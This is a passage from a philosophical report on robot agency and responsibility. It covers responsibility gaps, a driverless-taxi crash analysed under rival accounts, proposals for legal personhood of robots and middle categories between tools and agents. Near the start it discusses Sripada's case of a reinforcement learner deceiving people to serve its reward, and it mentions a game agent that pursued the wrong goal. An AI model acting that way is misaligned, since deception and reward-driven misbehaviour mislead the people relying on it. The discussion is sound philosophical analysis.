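Sripada considers several possible solutions. Making the agent's world more complicated changes nothing, and adding randomness only makes the agent less predictable. Engineers could let it choose among reward functions, but it would need a higher-order reward to guide the choice, and somebody would have to specify that too. The agent could also learn to reason about morality. It may then stop deceiving people if it is rewarded for doing whatever morality requires, but if it is rewarded for serving its own interests, it can follow the same moral argument without being motivated to act on it.

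One reply is that agents with different rewards might eventually converge on the right aims, just as people who start with different opinions tend to converge as evidence accumulates. Sripada answers that opinions correspond to the agent's estimates of which actions bring reward, which learning does correct. The reward itself corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which we score opinions, and evidence doesn't change that standard.

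Sripada adds that humans may also be reinforcement learners, which is an open empirical question. If they are, nobody is truly responsible for anything. Responsibility would then no longer separate robots from people, and robots could not stand between instruments and moral agents, because there would be no moral agents.

Sripada's argument is open to doubt. A nurse who cares above all about her patients may be unable to neglect them knowingly, and most people would give her credit for that. So being unable to act against what one cares about most doesn't by itself remove responsibility. The argument must then depend on the agent's never having chosen what it cares about and being unable to change it. That is close to Galen Strawson's older argument, which Sripada hoped to do without, that people are responsible for their actions only if they are responsible for the desires behind them. Sripada's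 argument also assumes that a trained machine pursues its reward, but the program that learned to run past the coin in a video game apparently pursued something else.

### One crash under each account

Suppose a driverless taxi pulls out in front of a bus to get around roadworks, predicting that the bus will let it in. The bus doesn't, and a woman on board falls and breaks her wrist. The taxi's passenger was reading, and it happened too fast for the company's remote staff to step in. The prediction came from training, the company had tested the software carefully, and there had been no earlier trouble with buses.

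| Account | What it implies about the crash |
|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody could control or foresee this prediction, so there is a gap. |
| Sparrow | The more the choice was really the car's, the less fair it is to blame the company, and nobody can punish the car. |
| Nyholm | The company is the main responsible party because it monitors and updates the car. The passenger only chose the destination. |
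| Köhler | The company used an instrument with care, so this was probably an accident. |
| Floridi and Sanders | The car is accountable if it was the source of the harm, so the company should correct or withdraw it. |
| Strasser | If the car is a minimal moral agent, it may bear a share, because only the car could have reacted in time. |
| Sripada | If the car is a reinforcement learner, it isn't truly responsible, and perhaps nobody at the company is either. |

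If two of the company's taxis had nearly hit buses in the same way the week before, and a manager had put the reports aside, the company could have foreseen the crash. There would then be no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes, and Köhler would call the company careless. Yet the car would be the same, and it would have made the same prediction using the same network.

Now suppose the reports were the same, but the car had followed a simple rule that an engineer wrote years ago: "buses give way to vehicles in front of them". Hardly anybody would call that car an agent, but the manager would be just as much to blame for ignoring the reports. In this case, responsibility depends on what people knew and did, and the car's agency hardly matters.

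Unlike a single driver, the company knows after millions of miles roughly how many collisions its fleet will have in a year, even if it cannot foresee any particular one. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they cannot rule out a particular error. But the company needs them to decide whether the fleet is safe enough to run, and it is responsible for that decision even in a year when every collision was an accident.

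### What status the law might give robots

Courts can compensate someone harmed by a robot without finding anybody to blame. Under strict liability, a company pays for certain kinds of harm even if it took every precaution. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) favours this for AI accidents and bases it on the rule that employers are liable for harm their employees cause at work. The article prefers comparing AI to employees over comparing it to products, animals, "electronic persons" or slaves. A court could adopt the rule without believing that a robot is actually an employee.

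In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission to consider, among other options, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run. These robots would be responsible for repairing any damage they cause. Cofone (2018), in *Servers and Waiters*, describes the resolution as declaring that robots already are electronic persons, but it only asked the Commission to consider creating that status. Cofone thinks the law should stop sorting these machines into tools and people, and instead assign rights and responsibilities along a continuum between the two.

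In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics wrote to the Commission to oppose the idea. They thought it was based on an overestimate of even the most advanced robots and drew too much on science fiction. They also argued that no existing form of personhood would fit. Modelling a robot's legal status on that of a human being would give it human rights, while modelling it on that of a company would require people to direct the robot.

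Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised a more practical objection in 2017, that people could use a robot with legal personhood to avoid liability. Ning and Ding (2026) call this "responsibility laundering" in *Beyond Tools and Persons*. If the taxi in the crash were a legal person, the woman with the broken wrist would have to sue the taxi, which might own nothing, while the company kept the fares. Lawmakers could require every robot to carry insurance, but they could just as well require the company to carry it.

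Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list that includes plants and bodies of water. Pope Leo XIV also opposes the idea, and told a group of AI scientists in October 2026 that giving these systems rights or personhood could obscure human responsibility, Catholic World News reported.

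Ning and Ding regard such bans as a sign that the law lacks intermediate options, and propose three graded statuses. They rate a system as minimal, moderate or deep on four dimensions: cyber (computing), physical action, social relationships and thinking, or CPST. "Confined Actors", such as factory robots and recommendation algorithms, would come under stricter product liability. People who make and deploy "Socially-Aware Interactors", such as companion robots and AI tutors, would have duties of care. "CPST-Integrated Agents", which rate as deep on all four dimensions, would have a limited legal personhood like a company's. Most of Ning and Ding's examples of this last group are future systems.

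The middle status would give a companion robot some protection against being switched off arbitrarily by its manufacturer. Ning and Ding say this protection is for the elderly person who depends on the robot and doesn't imply that the robot has interests. They also put AI tutors without bodies in the middle group. A driverless car that forms no relationships with its passengers would probably stay close to the factory robots and outside the middle group, even though driverless cars did most to raise the question of the responsibility gap.

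Ning and Ding say that regulators must first settle "what kind of entity" they are governing, but their proposal classifies robots by what they do and how people relate to them. In one of their examples, a robot bought for cleaning gradually becomes an elderly person's main companion. Its technical specifications have not changed, but it has acquired a new role, in this report's terms, and it moves to a higher legal category.

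Legal categories often group unlike things together, because they exist to settle who may own, sue or pay whom. Companies are legal persons, and so, since 2017, is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, though a river and a company are different kinds of thing. The law has also treated human beings as property, which was a crime against them and never made them things. A parliament might have excellent reasons to create a status between property and person, but the new status would not make a robot half an agent. The bans don't prove that robots are only tools either, since Idaho's list covers things as different as guide dogs and rocks.

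## Proposals for a category in between

A real class of things between instruments and agents, unlike a legal status, would have to exist independently of the law. Liquids, which lie between solids and gases, show what such a class might be like. Their example suggests four conditions that a category in between has to meet, and the question about robots adds a fifth.

1. Its members share something that neither neighbour has. A liquid settles to a level surface, which solids and gases don't do.
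2. Knowing that something belongs to the category lets one predict more about it. Someone who learns only that a tank holds a liquid can expect it to slosh, and to drip through a crack.
3. It is more than the blurred border of a scale. Dusk comes between day and night, but only because no exact moment separates them.
4. It survives a change of observer or use. A stone stops being a paperweight when somebody throws it, but water is liquid whatever anyone uses it for.
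5. It covers robots because they have bodies. If chatbots belong to it for the same reason as robots, the body has nothing to do with it.

A category can be useful without meeting these conditions. Doctors have good reasons to call some patients overweight, although the word only marks a range on a scale. But people who propose a middle category for machines often say that it describes what the machines are, and the conditions can be used to check that claim.

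### Tools with psychological capacities

The principles of robotics published by the EPSRC, a British public funder of engineering research, describe robots as "just tools". Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, objects that this assumes we already know how far robotics can go. He grants that most robots are little more than tools, but he expects new entities that combine some properties of tools with psychological capacities that people had thought only complex organisms could have. He calls their status "liminal", meaning on a threshold, because they are neither living nor simply mechanical.

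Prescott is right that a set of principles cannot determine what engineers will manage to build. It is less clear why the new entities would stand *between* tools and agents. A guide dog also combines usefulness with psychological capacities, and it is fully a tool and fully an agent. Robots, unlike dogs, are not alive, but being alive is different from being an agent, since few people would call an oak tree an agent even though it is alive.

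Still, "psychological capacities without life" describes neither hammers, which have no psychological capacities, nor dogs, which are alive. It also supports some predictions, such as that the thing needs no sleep and that its makers can save a copy of it. But Prescott's description fits a software agent that plans and remembers as well as it fits a humanoid, since both are lifeless. He also cites evidence that people will treat robots as more than tools even when they can plainly see the machinery, but this, like the evidence from the children who met Robovie, is about people rather than robots.

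### Between using a tool and dealing with a partner

Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Quasi-Sociality*, start from conversations with language models. They suggest that some interactions with AI are neither mere tool use nor properly social, and that future models might be junior participants in joint actions. Strasser (2024), in *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, calls an interaction quasi-social if the person uses ordinary social skills and the machine has features that make this more than a metaphor. For example, someone making a bed with a humanoid robot might ask "Could you take that corner?", as they would ask a friend. The robot then takes the corner, so the person isn't just pretending to interact with it socially.

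Under the standard theories of joint action, a person and a machine would not count as making the bed together. Strasser thinks those theories are too strict, since they also exclude small children, who obviously do things with their parents. Her alternative allows one partner to contribute much less than the other, but the machine must still anticipate what the person will do next. There must also be some sense of commitment, though in the most minimal case only the person has it. If the person's commitment were enough, a violinist could act jointly with a violin, so her account depends almost entirely on whether the machine can anticipate its partner.

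Strasser considers adding a third category alongside tools and social agents, but argues that this would replace one gap with two. The same objection would apply however many categories were added. It is a weak objection, because categories can be useful even when some cases fall between them, as slush does between ice and water.

She prefers a scale that runs from mere tool use, through social interaction with machines, animals and infants, to interaction between adults. In *Inbetweenism*, Strasser (2026) argues that AI produces cases that fit neither side of the division between tools and social agents, and offers a wide variety of categories for them. The scale is simpler, but its steps are hard to order. A chatbot is far better than a dog at conversation, while the dog may be better at noticing that its owner is upset. As with Dung's dimensions of agency, a single scale cannot show both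 differences.

Quasi-sociality meets the conditions above poorly, partly because Strasser wants a gradual account and so has no reason to claim a sharply distinct kind. A machine's status also depends on what it is doing. The humanoid is a quasi-social partner while it helps with the bed, but not while it folds towels in an empty house. The idea was developed for language models, so it doesn't require a body.

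In 2025, Franda and Sansò replied in *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents* that quasi-sociality suits young children and animals but not machines. Children and animals understand less than adults do, but their emotions help them connect with others. Machines lack emotions, so Franda and Sansò explore the view that machines are "non-social agents", which act with purpose but cannot enter into genuine social relations.

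Not every social relation may require emotion. Two strangers who trade shares through an exchange feel nothing for each other, yet Franda and Sansò themselves include trading among the things people usually regard as social. AbuMusab takes the opposite view from Franda and Sansò in *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, arguing that the ability to converse is enough to make a chatbot a social agent.

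Both sides of this dispute accept that the machines are agents. They can do so because the scale from tool use to social interaction is different from the scale from instrument to agent. A solitary spider has hardly any social life, but it is no less an agent when it repairs its web. So a robot may be fully an agent even if dealing with it is only partly social.

### Good at means, silent about ends

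Strasser and Wilby develop the middle position further in *The AI-Stance*. They argue that neither Dennett's intentional stance nor his design stance suits a machine that works with people. Someone who takes the intentional stance credits the machine with too much, and some philosophers would infer that it is morally responsible. Someone who takes the design stance predicts that the machine will do what its makers designed it to do, and so credits it with too little, because it reasons well within its own field.

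Strasser and Wilby propose a separate stance toward such machines, which treats them as fully rational about means but as having no part in choosing ends. A person can leave the means entirely to the machine but has to supply the goal. This makes working with a machine unlike working with a colleague, who shares the goal. Two people are not really making hollandaise sauce together if one of them is cooking at gunpoint, because that person doesn't share the goal. Strasser and Wilby doubt that any existing machine can intend a goal at all.

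The category of things that are skilled at finding means but get their ends from outside is more promising than quasi-sociality. It excludes hammers, which can't find means, and also dogs and people, which have ends of their own. It also supports the useful prediction that a machine of this kind should pursue a new goal as readily as its old one, whereas a guide dog retrained as a sniffer dog still wants food.

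Strasser and Wilby expected machines to reason only within the field they were designed for, and thought that machines would not weigh up ends until there was a general intelligence, which they did not expect soon. But the general-purpose model that directed the humanoid in the kitchen is not limited to one field. If its owner wants to vacuum at three in the morning, it can point out that the neighbours are asleep and suggest waiting. Strasser and Wilby could answer that it does this only because its developers trained it to be considerate. That may be so, but the machine is still commenting on ends, and the dispute is then about whether those ends are its own.

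They also restrict the stance to machines taking part in a social interaction, and leave other cases to future research. So they have not described a category that a humanoid still belongs to when nobody is interacting with it. A chess program that advises a player also fits their description well, even though it has no body.

### Skills that do not get rusty

The proposal closest to a real third kind is about abilities. In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish the abilities of agents, which take work to acquire and keep, from the dispositions of objects, which don't. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, but a dog can sit on command only because it has practised, and it gradually loses the ability if it goes long enough without being asked to sit.

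Kasirzadeh and McGeer follow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in distinguishing two kinds of ability, habits and skills. Reciting the alphabet is a habit because people do it much the same way each time, whereas mountaineering is a skill because climbers have to adjust to every new slope, and each climb changes how they tackle the next one.

They then compare two sorts of AI. A chess program that follows fixed rules may lose to the same strategy a hundred times without changing its play, so its talent for chess is more like the glass's fragility. A system that learns by reinforcement has to try things and use the feedback, as the dog did. But Kasirzadeh and McGeer find four ways in which its abilities differ from a person's:

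- **Acquisition.** People learn in varied surroundings, with teachers who know which mistakes beginners make. A machine may learn from a narrower range of situations, but its makers can copy the finished ability to other machines all at once.
- **Upkeep.** Musicians and athletes get worse if they stop practising. A trained network keeps its ability without practice.
- **Reliability.** A machine doesn't get tired or distracted, but a simpler one may fail when conditions differ only slightly from its training, and at points where no person would.
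- **Adaptability.** A good driver soon gets used to a different car or to driving on the other side of the road. Simpler learning systems cannot do this, though more advanced ones are catching up.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer conclude that these machines have a third type of ability, which they call "blended". The name fits because the ability comes from practice, as a dog's does, but then lasts without it, as fragility does. A humanoid that has learned to fold towels should therefore fold them just as well after a year in storage, and a thousand other humanoids could have learned the skill from it in the meantime, neither of which one could expect of a guide dog.

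The differences are less clear-cut than the name suggests. Many people can still ride a bicycle after decades without practice, though Kasirzadeh and McGeer list cycling among the abilities that decay. Networks can also lose old skills when they train on new ones. Two of the four differences are shrinking as machines get better at handling unfamiliar situations. Easy copying is the difference that seems likely to last, because nobody can transfer a pianist's skill to another pianist overnight.

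Kasirzadeh and McGeer call blended ability a type of *agent's* ability, which is a larger problem for anyone who wants a middle category. A machine with this ability would be an unusual agent rather than something less than an agent. They leave open whether it could be responsible. In their view, that depends on whether it understands what makes one way of doing a task better than another or merely adjusts to rewards.

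| Proposal | Something neither neighbour has? | Predicts more? | More than a blurred border? | Survives a change of observer or use? | Depends on a body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescott: liminal entities | Yes, psychological capacities without life | Somewhat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strasser and Schwitzgebel: quasi-social partners | No, if children and animals count too | A little | No | No | No |
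| Franda and Sansò: non-social agents | Purpose without emotion | Somewhat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strasser and Wilby: the AI-stance | Yes, skill at means with ends from outside | Yes | Yes, while machines have nothing to say about ends | No | No |
| Kasirzadeh and McGeer: blended ability | Yes, practice to learn but not to keep | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |

The last column has the same entry in every row. Blended ability, for example, covers the Go program AlphaGo, which has no body, but not a robot vacuum that only follows factory rules.

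A body might still affect such abilities. A humanoid's gears wear, so a grip that worked in January may slip by June unless the robot practises with its worn hands. Its skill would then need upkeep after all, like a pianist's. But a program that books flights also has to relearn its job when an airline redesigns its website, so wear to a body is only one of the changes that make upkeep necessary.

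### Gunkel's refusal of all three classes

Some philosophers think the search for a middle category is misguided because the two existing classes are themselves flawed. According to Ning and Ding, Western law distinguishes things, which people can own, from persons, who have rights and duties. In *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), Gunkel argues that attempts to fit robots into the existing categories fail. He calls the robot an anomaly and wants to rebuild the whole system of categories.

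Gunkel rejects a third class for robots modelled on the Roman law of slavery. Roman law treated enslaved people as their owners' property but let them manage part of the owner's wealth, known as the *peculium*. A robot could similarly handle money for its owner without being a legal person. But Roman law punished enslaved people for crimes they committed, and it is unclear what punishing a robot would involve. Gunkel also thinks that nobody can borrow the law of slavery without its history, and that borrowing it might revive the relation of master and slave in human society.

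The objection about punishment applies only to copying Roman law in full, since a modern law could keep the fund and drop the punishment. The objection about history is stronger, but it concerns what lawmakers ought to borrow. Neither rules out a third kind of thing, although Rome's third class was only a status that the law forced on persons.

It is also doubtful that an anomaly requires a new system of categories. The platypus lays eggs and feeds its young on milk, which contradicted the belief that all mammals bear live young. Zoologists gave up that belief and kept the class of mammals. Perhaps robots only require us to give up the belief that things people make and own cannot also act.

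### Status that depends on relationships

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, explain what they would put in place of the two classes. People usually decide whether something matters morally by an argument of this form:

1. Anything with a certain property, such as being able to suffer, has moral status.
2. This being has the property.
3. Therefore, it has moral status.

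Gunkel and Coeckelbergh object to basing moral status on a being's properties, because we don't know for certain which property to choose or how to detect it in others. They also think people first respond to something as if it matters and only afterwards find a property in it to justify their response. They conclude that moral status depends on a being's relation to us, not on its inner nature. Coeckelbergh adds that people help to create moral status by declaring it, and that their existing language and relationships shape what they see. *Towards a social-relational approach* extends the idea to the people involved, whose identities also depend on their relations with others.

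In *Is it time for robot rights?*, Müller (2021) replies that if a robot has moral status because someone feels responsible for it, then so do his pencils. He likes nice pencils and expects people to treat them with care, but it is close to absurd to conclude that they have moral status.

Requiring a whole society to share the feeling doesn't help. A society of pencil-worshippers could ask visitors to respect its customs, but the visitors would not have to conclude that pencils matter morally. Requiring people to want the feeling after thinking about it doesn't help either, since a worshipper may be very thoughtful. Müller objects more generally that, on a relational view, nobody can be right or wrong about moral status. Someone who says "robots have no moral status for us" could not be criticized either.

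Gunkel and Coeckelbergh deny that anything can be given any status. Once a community has established a status, that status is a social fact, and one person cannot change it at will, much as a banknote keeps its value when one shopper stops believing in it. This answers the case of the single pencil-lover but not that of the worshippers, who have a community's support.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh care a great deal about criticizing societies that denied moral status to some human beings, and the same difficulty arises here. If relationships within a society settle who has moral status, it is hard to say what these societies got wrong. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could appeal to the excluded people's relationships with one another, or to how those people saw things. But the excluded people's view deserved attention because of properties they had, namely the ability to think and suffer.

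Other critics say that the relational approach still depends on properties, because how we relate to something depends on what it is like. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh accept that properties play a part, but only as they appear to us within a relationship. This is a risky concession for robots because, as Müller points out, a maker can design a robot specifically to make people believe that it has moral status. The properties it appears to have may then reflect little more than the maker's skill. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026) rejects the relational approach and returns to inner qualities such as rationality, autonomy and self-awareness, but newborn babies have few of these qualities.

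A category based on people's relationships with things wouldn't single out robots either. Gunkel has suggested that social robots deserve special attention because they share people's physical and emotional space, unlike industrial robots, which seem cold. *Robot Rights?* (2020) answers that a social robot is no warmer than any other machine, and that people also fall in love with cars, espresso machines and houses. A category of things people have taken into their lives would include all of these, along with pets and chatbots.

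A category between instruments and agents that depends on people's attitudes toward robots might be real in the way money is, since robots would stop belonging to it only if everybody changed their minds. But people's attachment to a robot cannot determine whether the robot acts.

### Agency as something people ascribe

The philosopher Fabio Tollon applies a similar idea to agency itself, treating it as something people ascribe for practical purposes. On this view, a pedestrian crossing the road may be right to treat a driverless car as an agent, and a mechanic repairing the car may be right to treat it as a mechanism. The car wouldn't have to be halfway between the two, since each description serves a different purpose. But as with Dennett's intentional stance, something about the car must make the ascription useful, since treating a parked trailer as an agent wouldn't help anyone cross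 the road.

In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle go further and deny that agency is a property of individuals. They argue that it comes from social interaction and cannot be separated from accountability, meaning that others may praise or blame someone for an action and expect reasons for it. Whether something is an agent can therefore vary with the observer and the legal setting. They also consider it nonsense to say that AI systems have "more" agency than they used to. If they are right, nothing can stand between instruments and agents, because agency does not come in amounts.

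Part of Timaite and Castelle's evidence comes from languages such as Samoan, which can mark "the boy" in "the boy threw the rock" differently from "the boy" in "the boy fell". This lets anthropologists study whom speakers regard as responsible for an event. The rest comes from six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six gave the agent some control over its behaviour, but only the one by the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi included any element of accountability. His definition included obligation, such as being expected to return a favour.

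This shows that AI researchers and anthropologists use the word "agent" differently, but it doesn't show that the researchers' sense is empty. Timaite and Castelle themselves borrow an account of agency with two sides, accountability and flexibility. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and foreseeing how others will react. A system's flexibility depends on what the system can do, alone or with people and other machines. An observer can misjudge it, like the student who thought that a backpack wanted to go to the fireworks.

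It also seems possible to act without being accountable to anyone. A sailor alone on a desert island has nobody to answer to, and still builds a raft. Timaite and Castelle could say that he grew up among people who held him to account, and would have to answer to them again if he got home. They could not say this of a spider, which never answers to anyone.

Timaite and Castelle are more convincing when they warn, like the opponents of legal personhood for robots, that companies could pass the blame to their products. They call this "agency washing" and favour licences that settle who is accountable for what. They point out that California has both granted and revoked permission for driverless cars to operate. A licence can determine where a car may drive and who has to answer for a crash. But a car that lost its licence would still brake for a cyclist if somebody took it out, and for the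 same reasons as before.
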